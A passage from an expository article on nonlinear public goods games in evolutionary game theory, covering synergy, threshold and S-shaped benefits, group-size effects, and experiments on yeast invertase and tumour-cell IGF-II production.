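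Their main example has N = 8 and F = 5. Cooperators and defectors coexist if a is below −3, everyone defects if a is between −3 and 1, and both uniform populations are stable if a is above 1. For every a below −3, however, the pool shrinks as the last members join. At a = −4, a single contributor's payment grows ninefold, while eight contributors only get their money back. The pool is largest with four contributors, so each additional contributor makes everyone poorer, and full cooperation yields no net gain. Under the definition in the previous section, contributing to such a good is not a cooperative action. The model can produce coexistence without this problem. With F1 = 10 and FN = 8, for example, half the population cooperates and every contribution adds to the pool.

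Larger groups consistently do worse here. With a = 2 and F = 5, each extra member raises the barrier by 1/(4a) = 0.125, so it goes from 0.625 in groups of eight to 0.875 in groups of ten. In groups of eleven or more, only defection is stable. The barrier never comes back down, because the return on an extra contribution grows in equal steps. Whether large groups can sustain synergistic cooperation depends on how fast the synergy grows, and few researchers could tell from small groups whether it grows in equal steps or by equal ratios.

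### When defectors and cooperators benefit differently

Both models so far have at most one interior rest point, because their gains change sign at most once. Both also assume that a cooperator and a defector benefit equally from the good. Hauert and colleagues dropped this assumption in two ways.

In one version, defectors fight each other over their shares. Each other defector in the group multiplies a defector's benefit by u, a number between 0 and 1, while cooperators' payoffs stay the same. The original example uses groups of three with b = 3, c = 1.1 and u = 0.5. Suppose mild discounting, w = 0.9. Without fighting, the gains from switching to cooperation with zero, one and two cooperating co-players are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.29, and cooperation dies out. With fighting, they are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.29. Only the middle value changes, because fighting reduces a defector's payoff only when the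 group contains both a cooperator and another defector. A defector with one co-player of each type now gets 0.5 instead of 1, so cooperating gives a higher payoff. The population then has a barrier at x = 0.15 and a coexistence point at x = 0.65.

Competition among defectors thus sustains cooperation even when a lone cooperator takes a net loss and returns diminish. In the basic model, that combination always ends in full defection. Cooperators still cannot invade a population of defectors, because the first gain remains negative. The result also depends on cooperators not fighting, which Hauert and colleagues assume because fighting by everybody would amount to a smaller benefit for all.

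In the other version, the two types differ in how well they use the good, perhaps because they are in different physiological states. Each additional contribution is worth w times the previous one to cooperators and v times the previous one to defectors. With b = 3, c = 0.9 and v = 0.2, a defector gets only a fifth as much from a second cooperator as from the first. If w = 0.7, the first cooperator gains 0.1 by cooperating rather than defecting, the second loses 0.2 and the third gains 0.09. The population can settle at 21% cooperators, or reach full cooperation if it starts above 81%. When defectors instead make better use of the good (v = 1.8), the two types can coexist even if the good is synergistic for cooperators, up to w = 1.22.

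### Synergy in some groups, discounting in others

People often join a group without knowing whether its members will work well together. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* gives the example of basketball clubs that sign several stars: the Miami Heat won two championships that way, and the Brooklyn Nets won none. In its model each group is synergistic with probability p, with w = 1 + δ, and otherwise discounting, with w = 1 − δ. Players cannot tell in advance which kind they are in. With c = 1 and b = F, the average gain is

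g(x) = (F/N)[p(1 + δx)^(N − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − δx)^(N − 1)] − 1

The replicator equation uses average payoffs, so randomness itself has no effect on it, and the population behaves as if every group had the same blended returns. When synergistic groups are rarer than discounting ones, the value of an extra contributor can fall and then rise, a pattern that neither kind of group produces alone. It falls at first because the discounting groups dominate. It eventually rises if enough people contribute, because discounted contributions cannot fall below zero while synergistic ones grow without limit.

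This shape allows five outcomes. The paper illustrates each in groups of five, and solving g(x) = 0 with the paper's parameters gives the rest points.

| F | p | δ | Signs of the gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | − | All defect |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | − + | All cooperate if x starts above 0.67, otherwise all defect |
| 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | + | All cooperate |
| 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | + − | Coexistence with 32% cooperators |
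| 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | + − + | All cooperate if x starts above 0.69, otherwise coexistence with 22% cooperators |

The first gain is F/N − 1 whatever p and δ are, because a lone contributor has nobody to combine with. A few cooperators can therefore invade a population of defectors exactly when F exceeds N, as in the linear game. The mixture changes what happens afterwards. In the last row, cooperators invade but stall at 22%, even though full cooperation would be stable if the population could reach it.

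In the paper's example, the gains in the last row run only from −0.018 to 0.033, against a cost of 1, and with p = 0.4 the two stable states exist together only if F is between 5 and about 5.14. The range is wider when synergy is rarer but stronger, running from 5 to about 6.8 with p = 0.2 and δ = 0.6. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* shows that a population can also have both stable states if everyone plays games of two sizes, one synergistic and the other discounting.

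Synergy can make full cooperation stable even when most groups have diminishing returns. With F = 4, p = 0.4 and δ = 0.6, a population reaches full cooperation from any starting share of cooperators above 48%, whereas a linear game would end in full defection. Strengthening both synergy and diminishing returns favours cooperation for the same reason that the blended returns turn upward.

Larger groups can again either hinder or help cooperation. For F = 5, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, groups of up to four always end in full cooperation, groups of six need more than 73% cooperators at the start, and groups of twenty need only 36%. The paper presents this as a sign that synergy makes large-scale cooperation possible. But the benefits in synergistic groups multiply by 1.4 with every contributor, so the large-group result depends on the same unchecked growth as in the 2006 model.

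The probability p is a fixed feature of the environment here, but *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets it change with how people behave.

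## Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some goods are worth nothing until enough people contribute. A sandbag flood barrier protects nobody if the river rises above it, and once it is high enough, extra bags add little. Russell Hardin called these step goods in 1982. In the simplest model, every member of a group of N receives B if at least M of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Each contributor gives up c whether or not the group reaches M.

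### The chance of deciding the outcome

If the co-players' choices are fixed, a player gains from contributing only when exactly M − 1 co-players also contribute. The player then secures B at a cost of c, a gain of B − c. If fewer than M − 1 co-players contribute, the group fails with or without the player, and if M or more contribute, it succeeds anyway. In both cases, contributing loses the player c.

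The chance of being in that position is the pivotal probability,

p(x) = (N − 1 choose M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M)

and the average gain from switching to cooperation is

g(x) = B·p(x) − c

Cooperators therefore increase when p(x) is above c/B and decrease when it is below. Plotting p(x) against x shows rest points where the curve crosses the horizontal line at height c/B. The shape of the curve depends on M.

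### When one contributor is enough

The case M = 1 is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann popularised in 1985. Everyone wants somebody to act and would rather it were somebody else. The pivotal probability is the chance that no co-player volunteers, (1 − x)^(N − 1). It falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it crosses c/B exactly once, at

x* = 1 − (c/B)^(1/(N − 1))

Any mixed population moves to this coexistence point as long as c is less than B. When c/B = 0.2, 33% of the population volunteers in groups of five, and 13% of groups have no volunteer. In groups of twenty, 8% of the population volunteers, and 18% of groups have no volunteer.

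Larger groups are less likely to contain a volunteer, and so less likely to succeed. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* describes this as a loss to the group that grows with its size, but Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that the average payoff stays the same. A volunteer always earns B − c, and at the coexistence point defectors must earn the same on average. Larger groups do fall further short of what they could achieve. If twenty people could appoint one volunteer, they would average B − c/20.

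### When everyone must contribute

If M = N, a player is pivotal only when all the co-players contribute, which has probability x^(N − 1). This curve rises from 0 to 1, so the crossing is now a coordination barrier:

xL = (c/B)^(1/(N − 1))

Cooperation dies out if the share of cooperators in the population starts below a barrier, and everyone ends up contributing if it starts above. When the cost of contributing, c, is 20% of the benefit, B, the barrier is 67% for groups of five and 92% for groups of twenty. Lowering the cost to 1% of B only reduces the barrier for groups of twenty to 78%.

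Once this population passes the barrier, every group succeeds, no contribution is wasted, and nobody gains by defecting, since a single defector would make the whole group fail.

### Thresholds in between

For any M between 2 and N − 1, the pivotal probability is zero at x = 0, where a single contributor cannot meet the threshold, and at x = 1, where the others already meet it. The curve has a single peak at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1). A line at height c/B crosses the curve twice or, if the cost is too high, not at all. When there are two crossings, the gain from contributing is negative below the coordination barrier xL, positive between xL and the coexistence point xR, and negative above xR.

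With N = 5 and M = 3, the pivotal probability is 6x²(1 − x)². Suppose c/B = 0.2. Then

6x²(1 − x)² = 0.2, so x(1 − x) = 0.1826, which gives xL = 0.240 and xR = 0.760

A population that starts with fewer than 24% cooperators ends with none. From any other mixed starting point, it settles at 76% cooperators, and 91% of its groups then have enough contributors.

The curve peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals 6/16 = 0.375. If c/B is higher than that, nobody contributes in the long run, whatever the starting point. As c/B rises towards this limit, the share of groups that succeed at the coexistence point falls slowly at first, from 97% when c/B is 0.1 to 78% when it is 0.3, and then faster, to 50% just below 0.375. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, find that the cost only slightly affects how much of the good a population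 produces, as long as the coexistence point exists. In groups of five, this holds only when the cost is well below the limit.

They also point out that a collapse is hard to undo. Suppose c/B rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.2. If the share of cooperators has fallen below 24% in the meantime, it keeps falling, even though c/B is back at a level that once supported 76%.

The other thresholds for groups of five, again with c/B = 0.2, show how the three cases are connected.

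| Threshold M | Cooperation can last if c/B is below | Barrier | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 33% | 87% | 0.80 B |
| 2 | 0.42 | 6% | 55% | 87% | 0.76 B |
| 3 | 0.375 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 0.75 B |
| 4 | 0.42 | 45% | 94% | 97% | 0.78 B |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 B |

A high threshold makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once established. The highest contribution cost at which cooperation can persist is lowest for intermediate thresholds, because a player's contribution is less likely to decide whether the group reaches the threshold when the number of contributing co-players could be either too low or too high.

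For M = 3, the average payoff of 0.75 B is not far from the best that a randomly mixed population could achieve, which is 0.81 B at 91% cooperators. The population settles where B·p(x) equals c, but the average payoff is highest where N·B·p(x) equals c, because a contribution that decides the outcome gives B to all N members. If groups could assign roles, three members would contribute, two would not, and the average payoff would be 0.88 B. Nöldeke and Peña leave such arrangements out because they assume that group members are all alike.

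### Why larger groups find it harder

When the threshold is a bare majority, M = (N + 1)/2, the pivotal probability peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals the chance that exactly half of the N − 1 co-players contribute. This chance shrinks as the group grows, and so does the highest cost at which cooperation can persist.

| Group size | Threshold | Highest sustainable c/B | Barrier if c/B = 0.05 | Coexistence point if c/B = 0.05 |
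|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 10% | 90% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.176 | 33% | 67% |
| 101 | 51 | 0.080 | 45% | 55% |
| 1,001 | 501 | 0.025 | None | None, all defect |

The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of group size, so a group four times as large can bear about half the cost per member. The two rest points also move closer together as groups grow. In groups of 101, the share of cooperators at the coexistence point is ten percentage points above the level below which cooperation collapses.

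The result is milder if M stays fixed as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the highest sustainable c/B still falls with each added member, but towards a positive limit. For M = 3, it falls from 0.375 in groups of five to 0.271 in very large ones. At c/B = 0.2, cooperation therefore survives in groups of any size, though the share of groups that reach the threshold falls from 91% for groups of five to 65% for groups of a hundred and 64% in the limit. With higher thresholds, cooperation can end abruptly as the group grows. When M = 6 and c/B = 0.2, it is sustainable in groups of up to 22 but not in groups of 23.

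Nöldeke and Peña present these results as support for a claim in Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that larger groups do less to further their common interests. Adding a member provides one more potential contributor but makes each member contribute less often. Hindriks and Pancs had concluded in 2002 that the net effect on the chance of success was indeterminate. Nöldeke and Peña show that at the coexistence point the second effect always outweighs the first, so both the chance of success and the average payoff fall. The total number of contributors can still rise. With M = 3, this happens in sufficiently large groups if c/B is below about 0.1, so a larger group may contribute more in total and still fail more often.

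With a fixed threshold, however, larger groups again have a lower barrier. For M = 3 and c/B = 0.2, it drops from 24% in groups of five to about 1% in groups of a hundred. The results also assume that everyone has the same cost and benefit and knows it. In a volunteer's dilemma where costs and benefits differ and are private, Johnson found in 2002 that average payoffs rise with group size.

### Refunds and other payment rules

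The barrier arises because contributors lose their money if the group fails. Organisers can remove this risk by refunding contributions if the group misses its target. Other rules change the gains from switching in different ways.

| When contributors pay c | Gain with fewer than M − 1 cooperating co-players | Gain with exactly M − 1 | Gain with M or more | Outcome for N = 5, M = 3, c/B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
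| Always | −c | B − c | −c | All defect if x starts below 0.24, otherwise 76% cooperate |
| Only if the group succeeds | 0 | B − c | −c | 77% cooperate |
| Only if the group fails | −c | B | 0 | All defect if x starts below 0.21, otherwise all cooperate |

With refunds, the first nonzero gain is positive, so full defection is unstable and the barrier disappears. Peña and colleagues use this to give short proofs of results that Höffler and Herold had reached separately in economics. Refunds barely change the stable share of cooperators, which rises from 76% to 77%. They mainly get cooperation started and let it survive at higher costs. At c/B = 0.6, a population without refunds ends in full defection, whereas one with refunds settles at 45% cooperators, and 41% of its groups succeed.

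Cooperation may spread slowly at first, however. When cooperators are 1% of the population, a player meets exactly two of them among four co-players about six times in ten thousand. The advantage of cooperating is then only about 0.0005 B, which chance can outweigh in a finite population. Nöldeke and Peña show that even with refunds, payoffs and success at the stable point decline as groups grow, at least when costs are low enough.

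Making contributors pay only when their group fails has the opposite effect. A player who contributes to a group that would succeed anyway loses nothing, so full cooperation becomes stable, but the barrier to reaching it remains.

Contributors may also share the work, as when an Amish community builds a church or neighbours stack sandbags against a flood, two examples from Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*. Each job has a fixed total cost c. If k people contribute and k is at least M, the cost to each is c/k. If fewer than M contribute, each does as much as one person can, at a cost of c/M.

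When one contributor is enough, sharing the cost encourages volunteers. In groups of five with c/B = 0.2, it raises the proportion of volunteers from 33% to 46%. When the threshold is more than one contributor but less than the whole group, Souza and colleagues find the same pattern as before, with a barrier and a coexistence point below a critical cost and only defection above it. The critical cost can exceed B because contributors split it. Their proof covers only this way of sharing costs, but Peña and colleagues extend it to any rule under which contributors always pay something, however the amount depends on the number of contributors.

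### When the good keeps growing above the threshold

Many goods keep improving past the threshold. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) combines a threshold with the linear game. If at least M members contribute, the pool is multiplied by F and split equally among all members. If fewer do, the contributions are lost.

Pacheco and colleagues give the example of lions in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Two lionesses, called wings, attack a herd from either side and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This hunt is impossible with two lionesses, works with three, and works better with four.

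A player with M or more cooperating co-players gets Fc/N back from a contribution, as in the linear game. A player with exactly M − 1 gets much more, because the contribution releases the value of all M contributions, or MFc/N. The average gain is

g(x) = c[(F/N)·R(x) − 1]

where R(x) is the chance that at least M co-players contribute plus M times the pivotal probability. R(x) starts at 0, rises to a peak above 1 at x = M/N, and falls back to 1 at x = 1. This gives three regimes, here with the example of N = 5 and M = 3.

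| Range of F | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below N/R(M/N) | All defect | F below 3.31 |
| From N/R(M/N) to N | All defect if x starts below xL, otherwise coexistence at xR | F = 4: xL = 0.41, xR = 0.82 |
| N or more | All defect if x starts below xL, otherwise all cooperate | F = 6: xL = 0.29 |

(The article's main text gives the critical ratio F/N as R(M/N). The proof in the supplement by Pacheco and colleagues shows that it is 1/R(M/N), as used here.)

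A threshold can help cooperation even though its only change to the linear game is that groups with fewer than M contributors get nothing. With F = 4 in groups of five, the linear game always ends in full defection, while with a threshold of three, 82% of the population can keep cooperating. The threshold helps because the contribution that brings a group up to M is worth more when the group would otherwise get nothing. When F is above N, the threshold hurts cooperation. The linear game would then lead to full cooperation from any mixed start, but with the threshold, a population that starts with too few cooperators does not get there.

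Political scientists call the smallest game with a coexistence point "three in a boat, two must row". A player does better by rowing if exactly one of the others is rowing, but not if both are. With N = 3 and M = 2, R(x) is 4x − 3x², which peaks at 4/3, so coexistence requires F to be between 2.25 and 3. At F = 2.5, the barrier is at 46% cooperators and the coexistence point is at 88%.

Pacheco and colleagues class the lion hunt as a stag hunt, in which each animal does best to join if the others do. That requires F to be at least N, so that a fourth lioness gains by joining three. Observations from Etosha show that a hunt needs at least three lionesses and that four are more successful, but not that the fourth is better off hunting than waiting for a share. Pacheco and colleagues note a controversy over whether meat per hunter still rises in larger parties after deducting the energy spent.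 They suggest that in richer environments with larger prides, the lions' situation may be closer to that of the three in the boat.

### Smooth S-shaped benefits

A step is an extreme case. An S-shaped benefit rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the good approaches its maximum. Archetti and Scheuring describe such a good with the logistic function. If k members contribute, each member receives

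b(k) = B·[a(k) − a(0)]/[a(N) − a(0)], where a(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(k − h)))

The benefit rises fastest at h, and s sets how steep that rise is. The curve approaches a step as s grows. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line, which gives the linear public goods game.

Smoothing the step into an S-shaped benefit preserves the barrier and the coexistence point, because the gain from each additional contributor still rises to a single peak and then falls. As before, the cost must be higher than what the first and last contributors add, but lower than the average gain at the peak. A step good meets the first condition for any positive cost, since its first and last contributors add nothing.

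In groups of five with h = 2.5, the steepness of the curve matters a lot. A very steep curve is effectively the step good with M = 3.

| Steepness | Barrier and coexistence point exist if c/B is | Barrier if c/B = 0.2 | Coexistence point if c/B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Below 0.375 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| s = 2 | Between 0.04 and 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| s = 1 | Between 0.13 and 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
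| Linear | Never | – | – |

The rest points hardly move, though the range of costs in which they exist narrows quickly. The small movement fits Archetti and Scheuring's finding that a step approximates the curve well unless the curve is nearly straight. A step sustains cooperation at higher costs, but Archetti, Scheuring and Yu observe in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* (2020) that steeper curves bring the barrier and the coexistence point closer together, so a smaller disturbance can end cooperation.

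Moving h changes where the benefit rises fastest. If it rises fastest near the start, the first contributor may add more than c, which removes the barrier, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If it rises fastest near the end, the last contributor may add more than c, which makes full cooperation stable.

The pattern also appears when players choose how much to contribute, rather than all or nothing. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) studies this case with a benefit that is an S-shaped function of the total contribution. At intermediate thresholds, there is a stable level of contribution and an unstable level from which contributions move away. At high thresholds, only the unstable level remains.

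### Are linear games a fair default?

Theorists add mechanisms such as assortment to the linear game to sustain cooperation. Assortment means that cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance, for example because relatives live close together. Archetti and Scheuring think that biologists have looked for such mechanisms in many cases that do not need them, because most biological benefits are nonlinear. They argue that the shape of the benefit determines which dilemma a group faces, so assuming a linear benefit for every group is like assuming that every interaction between two individuals is a prisoner's dilemma.

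In 2020, Archetti and colleagues went further, claiming that linearity is "never true in biology". They give nine examples of curved relationships, from iron-binding molecules in bacteria to the share of coral reefs that would survive at different levels of warming. They chose these examples to illustrate their claim, so the examples cannot show how common strongly curved benefits are.

The linear game can predict the right outcome even when the benefit is curved. In the linear version of the five-player good, everyone cooperates if c/B is below 0.2 and everyone defects if it is above. The S-curve with s = 1 gives the same outcomes unless c/B is between 0.13 and 0.24. For the step good, however, the linear prediction is wrong or incomplete whenever c/B is below 0.375. Whether the linear game is accurate enough therefore depends on how steep the real curve is and on the cost of contributing,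 and both have to be measured.

One of Archetti and Scheuring's examples shows that curvature can also be irrelevant. Some *Salmonella* cells die while releasing toxins that help the survivors. In 2008, Ackermann and co-workers explained the persistence of this behaviour by assortment. Archetti and Scheuring reply that the measured benefit has diminishing returns, which allow cooperators and defectors to coexist without assortment. But that result assumes that cooperators share in the benefit, which a dead cell cannot do. A cell that switches from surviving to dying is worse off no matter what the others do, so some form of assortment still seems necessary here.

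Archetti and colleagues accept that a nonlinear benefit is not always enough to sustain cooperation. If the cost of contributing is too high for a coexistence point to exist, assortment can still sustain cooperation, as in the sterile workers of social insects, which give up reproduction altogether. They also describe what they call the origin problem, which is that a population of defectors has to get past the barrier before it can reach a coexistence point, and the game itself has no mechanism for this.

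The linear game's lasting advantage is its simplicity. Hauert and McAvoy point out that in an unstructured population, one linear game in a group of N is equivalent to each member playing a separate two-player game with each of the N − 1 others. A theorist can therefore isolate the effect of punishment or reputation by adding it to a game in which cooperation is certain to fail without it. This makes the linear game a useful baseline, but it is a poor guess at how the benefits of any particular good grow with contributions.

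In experiments with people, the effect of group size on cooperation also depends on the game. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) reports that laboratories typically use one of two designs. Larger groups cooperate more when the benefit of full cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players, and less when it is the same for every group size. The paper argues that most real goods lie between the two, with a benefit that rises quickly and then levels off. In its experiments with such a good, groups of intermediate size cooperated most.

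## Measured nonlinear returns in yeast and tumour cells

Hauert and McAvoy's examples of nonlinear public goods include yeast that digests sucrose and tumour cells that release a growth factor. Biologists have grown both kinds of cell alongside mutants that do not make the good and tracked which type became more common. In the theory's terms, the producers are cooperators and the mutants are defectors.

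Coexistence of producers and non-producers does not prove that the benefit is nonlinear, since producers may also persist by keeping part of the good or by living next to one another. A stronger test is to measure the benefit curve separately and check whether it predicts the observed mixture. It is fairly easy to measure how growth responds to a known amount of the good, but much harder to find out how many cells share what one producer releases.

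### Invertase in yeast

Budding yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose. When it has only sucrose, it makes the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell membrane. About 99% of these sugars diffuse away before the producer can take them up. About a tenth of strains do not secrete invertase, according to *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010).

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, grew invertase producers in well-mixed cultures with a strain that lacked the invertase gene. Each type increased when it was rare, so the cultures approached a mixture whether producers started out rare or common. They also measured how fast yeast grows at different glucose concentrations. Growth rises steeply while glucose is scarce and then flattens, which is direct evidence of diminishing returns,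 so they did not have to infer them from the coexistence.

Producers survive because they keep 1% of the sugar. Diminishing returns alone would not be enough, because a well-mixed flask is one very large group, and defectors would always be ahead by the cost c if all the sugar were shared.

Suppose a culture of only producers has one unit of glucose available per cell. If a fraction x of the cells are producers, non-producers get 0.99x units and producers get 0.99x + 0.01. For illustration, let growth equal glucose raised to the power 0.15, which gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

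| Share of producers | Growth of non-producers | Extra growth from the retained 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

If producing lowers growth by 0.01, the population settles at about 10% producers, and if it lowers growth by 0.02, at about 4%. If growth were proportional to glucose, the retained sugar would add 0.01 to a producer's growth whatever the share of producers, and either all cells or none would produce, depending on how much producing lowered growth. Producers and non-producers coexist in the flask only if producers keep some of the sugar and growth has diminishing returns to glucose.

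The same arithmetic predicts the effect of adding glucose. If the added glucose is 5% of what a culture of producers would make, then at a cost of 0.01 the stable share of producers falls from 10% to 5%, and at a cost of 0.02 producers disappear. Gore and co-workers changed the outcome both by adding glucose and by changing the cost, using producers that could not make the amino acid histidine and limiting its supply. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes three outcomes for this system, depending on the cost of invertase and the fraction of sugar that producers capture: producers take over, both types coexist, or non-producers take over. In a 2024 yeast experiment, *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, cooperation spread when cells kept more of the resource to themselves.

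Producers and cheats coexisted in these well-mixed cultures without clustering, but clustering did help producers when Gore and co-workers introduced it. *Games microbes play*, a summary of the work for a 2010 talk, reports that spatial structure always favoured cooperation, contrary to theoretical work by Hauert and Doebeli on the snowdrift game. It also notes that ordinary yeast stops making invertase when glucose is plentiful, and so cooperates only when competing with cheats. The model simplifies this behaviour by giving producers the same cost whichever cells surround them.

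A yeast culture growing on sucrose can also do best as a group with some non-producers in it, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Gore, commenting in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, pointed out that the best mixture will not last if the two types grow at different rates. The social optimum therefore need not be a stable rest point.

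### When the number of cells can change

The replicator equation tracks the share of cooperators and ignores the size of the population. Earlier yeast experiments largely ignored it too, because they started every growth cycle at the same cell density. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the density vary. Each day they moved 1/667 of every culture into fresh sucrose medium, so a culture had to grow 667-fold in a day to keep its size.

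Thinly spread cells cannot build up much glucose, and even producer-only cultures collapsed if they started with too few cells. Those that started with more settled at about 60,000 cells per microlitre.

Sanchez and Gore then started 60 mixed cultures at different densities and with different shares of producers, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Some died out. The others spiralled towards a density of about 58,000 cells per microlitre, with 8.6% producers. When there are many producers, glucose is plentiful and non-producers multiply faster. As producers become scarcer, there is less glucose, and producers regain the advantage because they keep some of what they make.

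The boundary between survival and extinction depends on both the density and the share of producers. It is not a coordination barrier, because the share of producers rose in the yeast cultures that died out. An equation for the share alone would show cooperation succeeding in those cultures.

Mixed cultures were almost as dense as pure cultures of producers, but they were much less able to survive a sharp dilution. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold instead of 667-fold for one day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died. By their figures for density and volume, both kinds of culture began that day with about 360 to 370 cells in a well, but only about 30 of the cells in each mixed culture were producers.

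The speed of a change mattered too. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one jump, only one of six mixed cultures survived. All six survived when the increase came in two steps, with time to adjust in between. Pure cultures survived either way. After a sudden increase, a mixed population still has only the small number of producers that was enough at the lower dilution.

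Sanchez and Gore measured part of the benefit curve directly. Producers grown at different densities had a slow and a fast growth phase, and Sanchez and Gore assumed that non-producers had the same two phases. Their model joins the phases with a sudden jump, though a steep but continuous rise gave the same predictions. They could not reuse the numbers from the growth measurements, which they had made under different conditions. The model predicted the spirals and the effects of the shocks well, but this supports the two phases more strongly than the exact shape of the curve. The cost to producers was partly artificial, because they needed histidine from the medium and non-producers could make their own.

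Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria whose public good protects against a lethal stress. They found that when a population is divided in space, a collapse caused by cheats can help cooperation persist.

Density can also affect coexistence without any secreted good. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (Zorrilla González and Travisano, 2026) reports this in another yeast. One strain forms clusters that sink quickly. The other grows faster, but its single cells sink quickly only if they attach to a cluster. Each day the experimenters let the cultures settle for seven minutes and kept only what had reached the bottom. Over 15 transfers, the single cells declined at every density, but faster in thinner cultures, where they met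 fewer clusters. The reported equilibrium shares are projections from fitted curves, which Zorrilla González and Travisano regard as descriptions of short-term trends. They varied how often the strains met, not the amount of a shared good, so they did not obtain a benefit curve.

### A growth factor in tumour cells

Insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II) is a protein that stimulates cells to divide and protects them from dying. Many cancers make unusually large amounts of it. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, compared two lines of mouse pancreatic tumour cells, one that makes IGF-II and one that lacks the gene for it.

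When the two tumour cell lines were grown separately without added IGF-II, non-producers grew more slowly than producers. As the IGF-II concentration rose, non-producers' growth followed an S-shaped curve, and at high concentrations they outgrew producers, which indicates that making IGF-II has a cost. Producers hardly responded to the added protein because they already made enough.

Next, Archetti and colleagues grew cells in medium taken from other cultures. Medium from producers made non-producers grow faster, and medium from non-producers had no significant effect. Non-producers outgrew producers in the producers' medium. IGF-II is the likely cause, but the two lines came from different mice and may differ in other ways. Also, only the producers carried a fluorescent marker, which was used to count them.

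At moderate costs, an S-shaped benefit should produce a barrier as well as a coexistence point. Archetti and colleagues could not easily change the cost, so they varied the amount of serum in the medium. Serum contains nutrients and growth factors, including IGF-II, so it reduces the value of what the cells make themselves.

| Serum in the medium | What happened to producers in mixed cultures |
|---|---|
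| Low | Increased in share, though non-producers did not disappear completely |
| Intermediate | Coexisted with non-producers, but could die out if they started rare |
| High (10%, the usual amount for these cells) | Declined rapidly |

Cultures with different starting mixtures, measured over five days, showed the same pattern. At lower serum concentrations, the producers' share fell when they were very rare or very common, and rose in between. As predicted, the coexistence point fell and the barrier rose as serum increased. Adding IGF-II had a similar effect to adding serum. This is stronger evidence, because serum also contains many other things that could favour one line over the other. Mixed cultures grew fastest at intermediate shares of producers, which also fits the model.

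In the letter *Complexity and stability in growing cancer cell populations* (2015), Gerlee and Altrock accepted that the experiment showed growth rates changing with the mixture, and that IGF-II production could be viewed as a public goods game. They had previously seen little direct evidence of such frequency dependence in cancer. Both later worked on a statistical analysis of the data, *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues, 2019). At 5% serum, their fitted model has a barrier at about 24% producers and a coexistence point at about 78%. Both points disappear at higher serum concentrations. Because the fit uses the same cultures, it does not replicate the experiment.

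### How far the good spreads

Kimmel and colleagues had to assume how many cells share the growth factor, because nobody had measured that number in these experiments. They fitted the model for every neighbourhood size from 4 to 40 cells, and their estimates of the two rest points depend on that range.

In the model of Archetti and colleagues, a cell shares IGF-II with a group of n cells, so its own production changes the share of producers in the group by 1/n. The most a cell can gain by producing therefore shrinks as the group grows. In one of their examples, the benefit rises fastest when 20% of the group produces (h = 0.2, with a steepness of s = 10), and a cell gains at most about 9% of the maximum benefit in groups of 30, but only about 0.9% in groups of 300. If the cost of producing is higher than this maximum gain, producers die out even if the benefit curve is S-shaped.

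The experiment with transferred medium shows that the beneficial substance spreads beyond the cell that makes it. But if it spread evenly through the dish, producers would get no more of it than other cells and would always do worse, because making it uses resources. So some of the benefit must remain local, or producers must keep more of the substance.

Archetti and colleagues chose the local explanation. They simulated 1,000 cells in a flat layer and found that producers and non-producers coexisted stably, as in the well-mixed model. There were fewer producers when the growth factor spread farther. They concluded that a nonlinear benefit maintains cooperation without assortment, but Kimmel and colleagues point out that a small neighbourhood is itself a form of assortment, because every producer counts as a member of its own group. The disagreement is partly about what "assortment" means,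 but any explanation of the coexistence depends on a limited neighbourhood or on private benefits.

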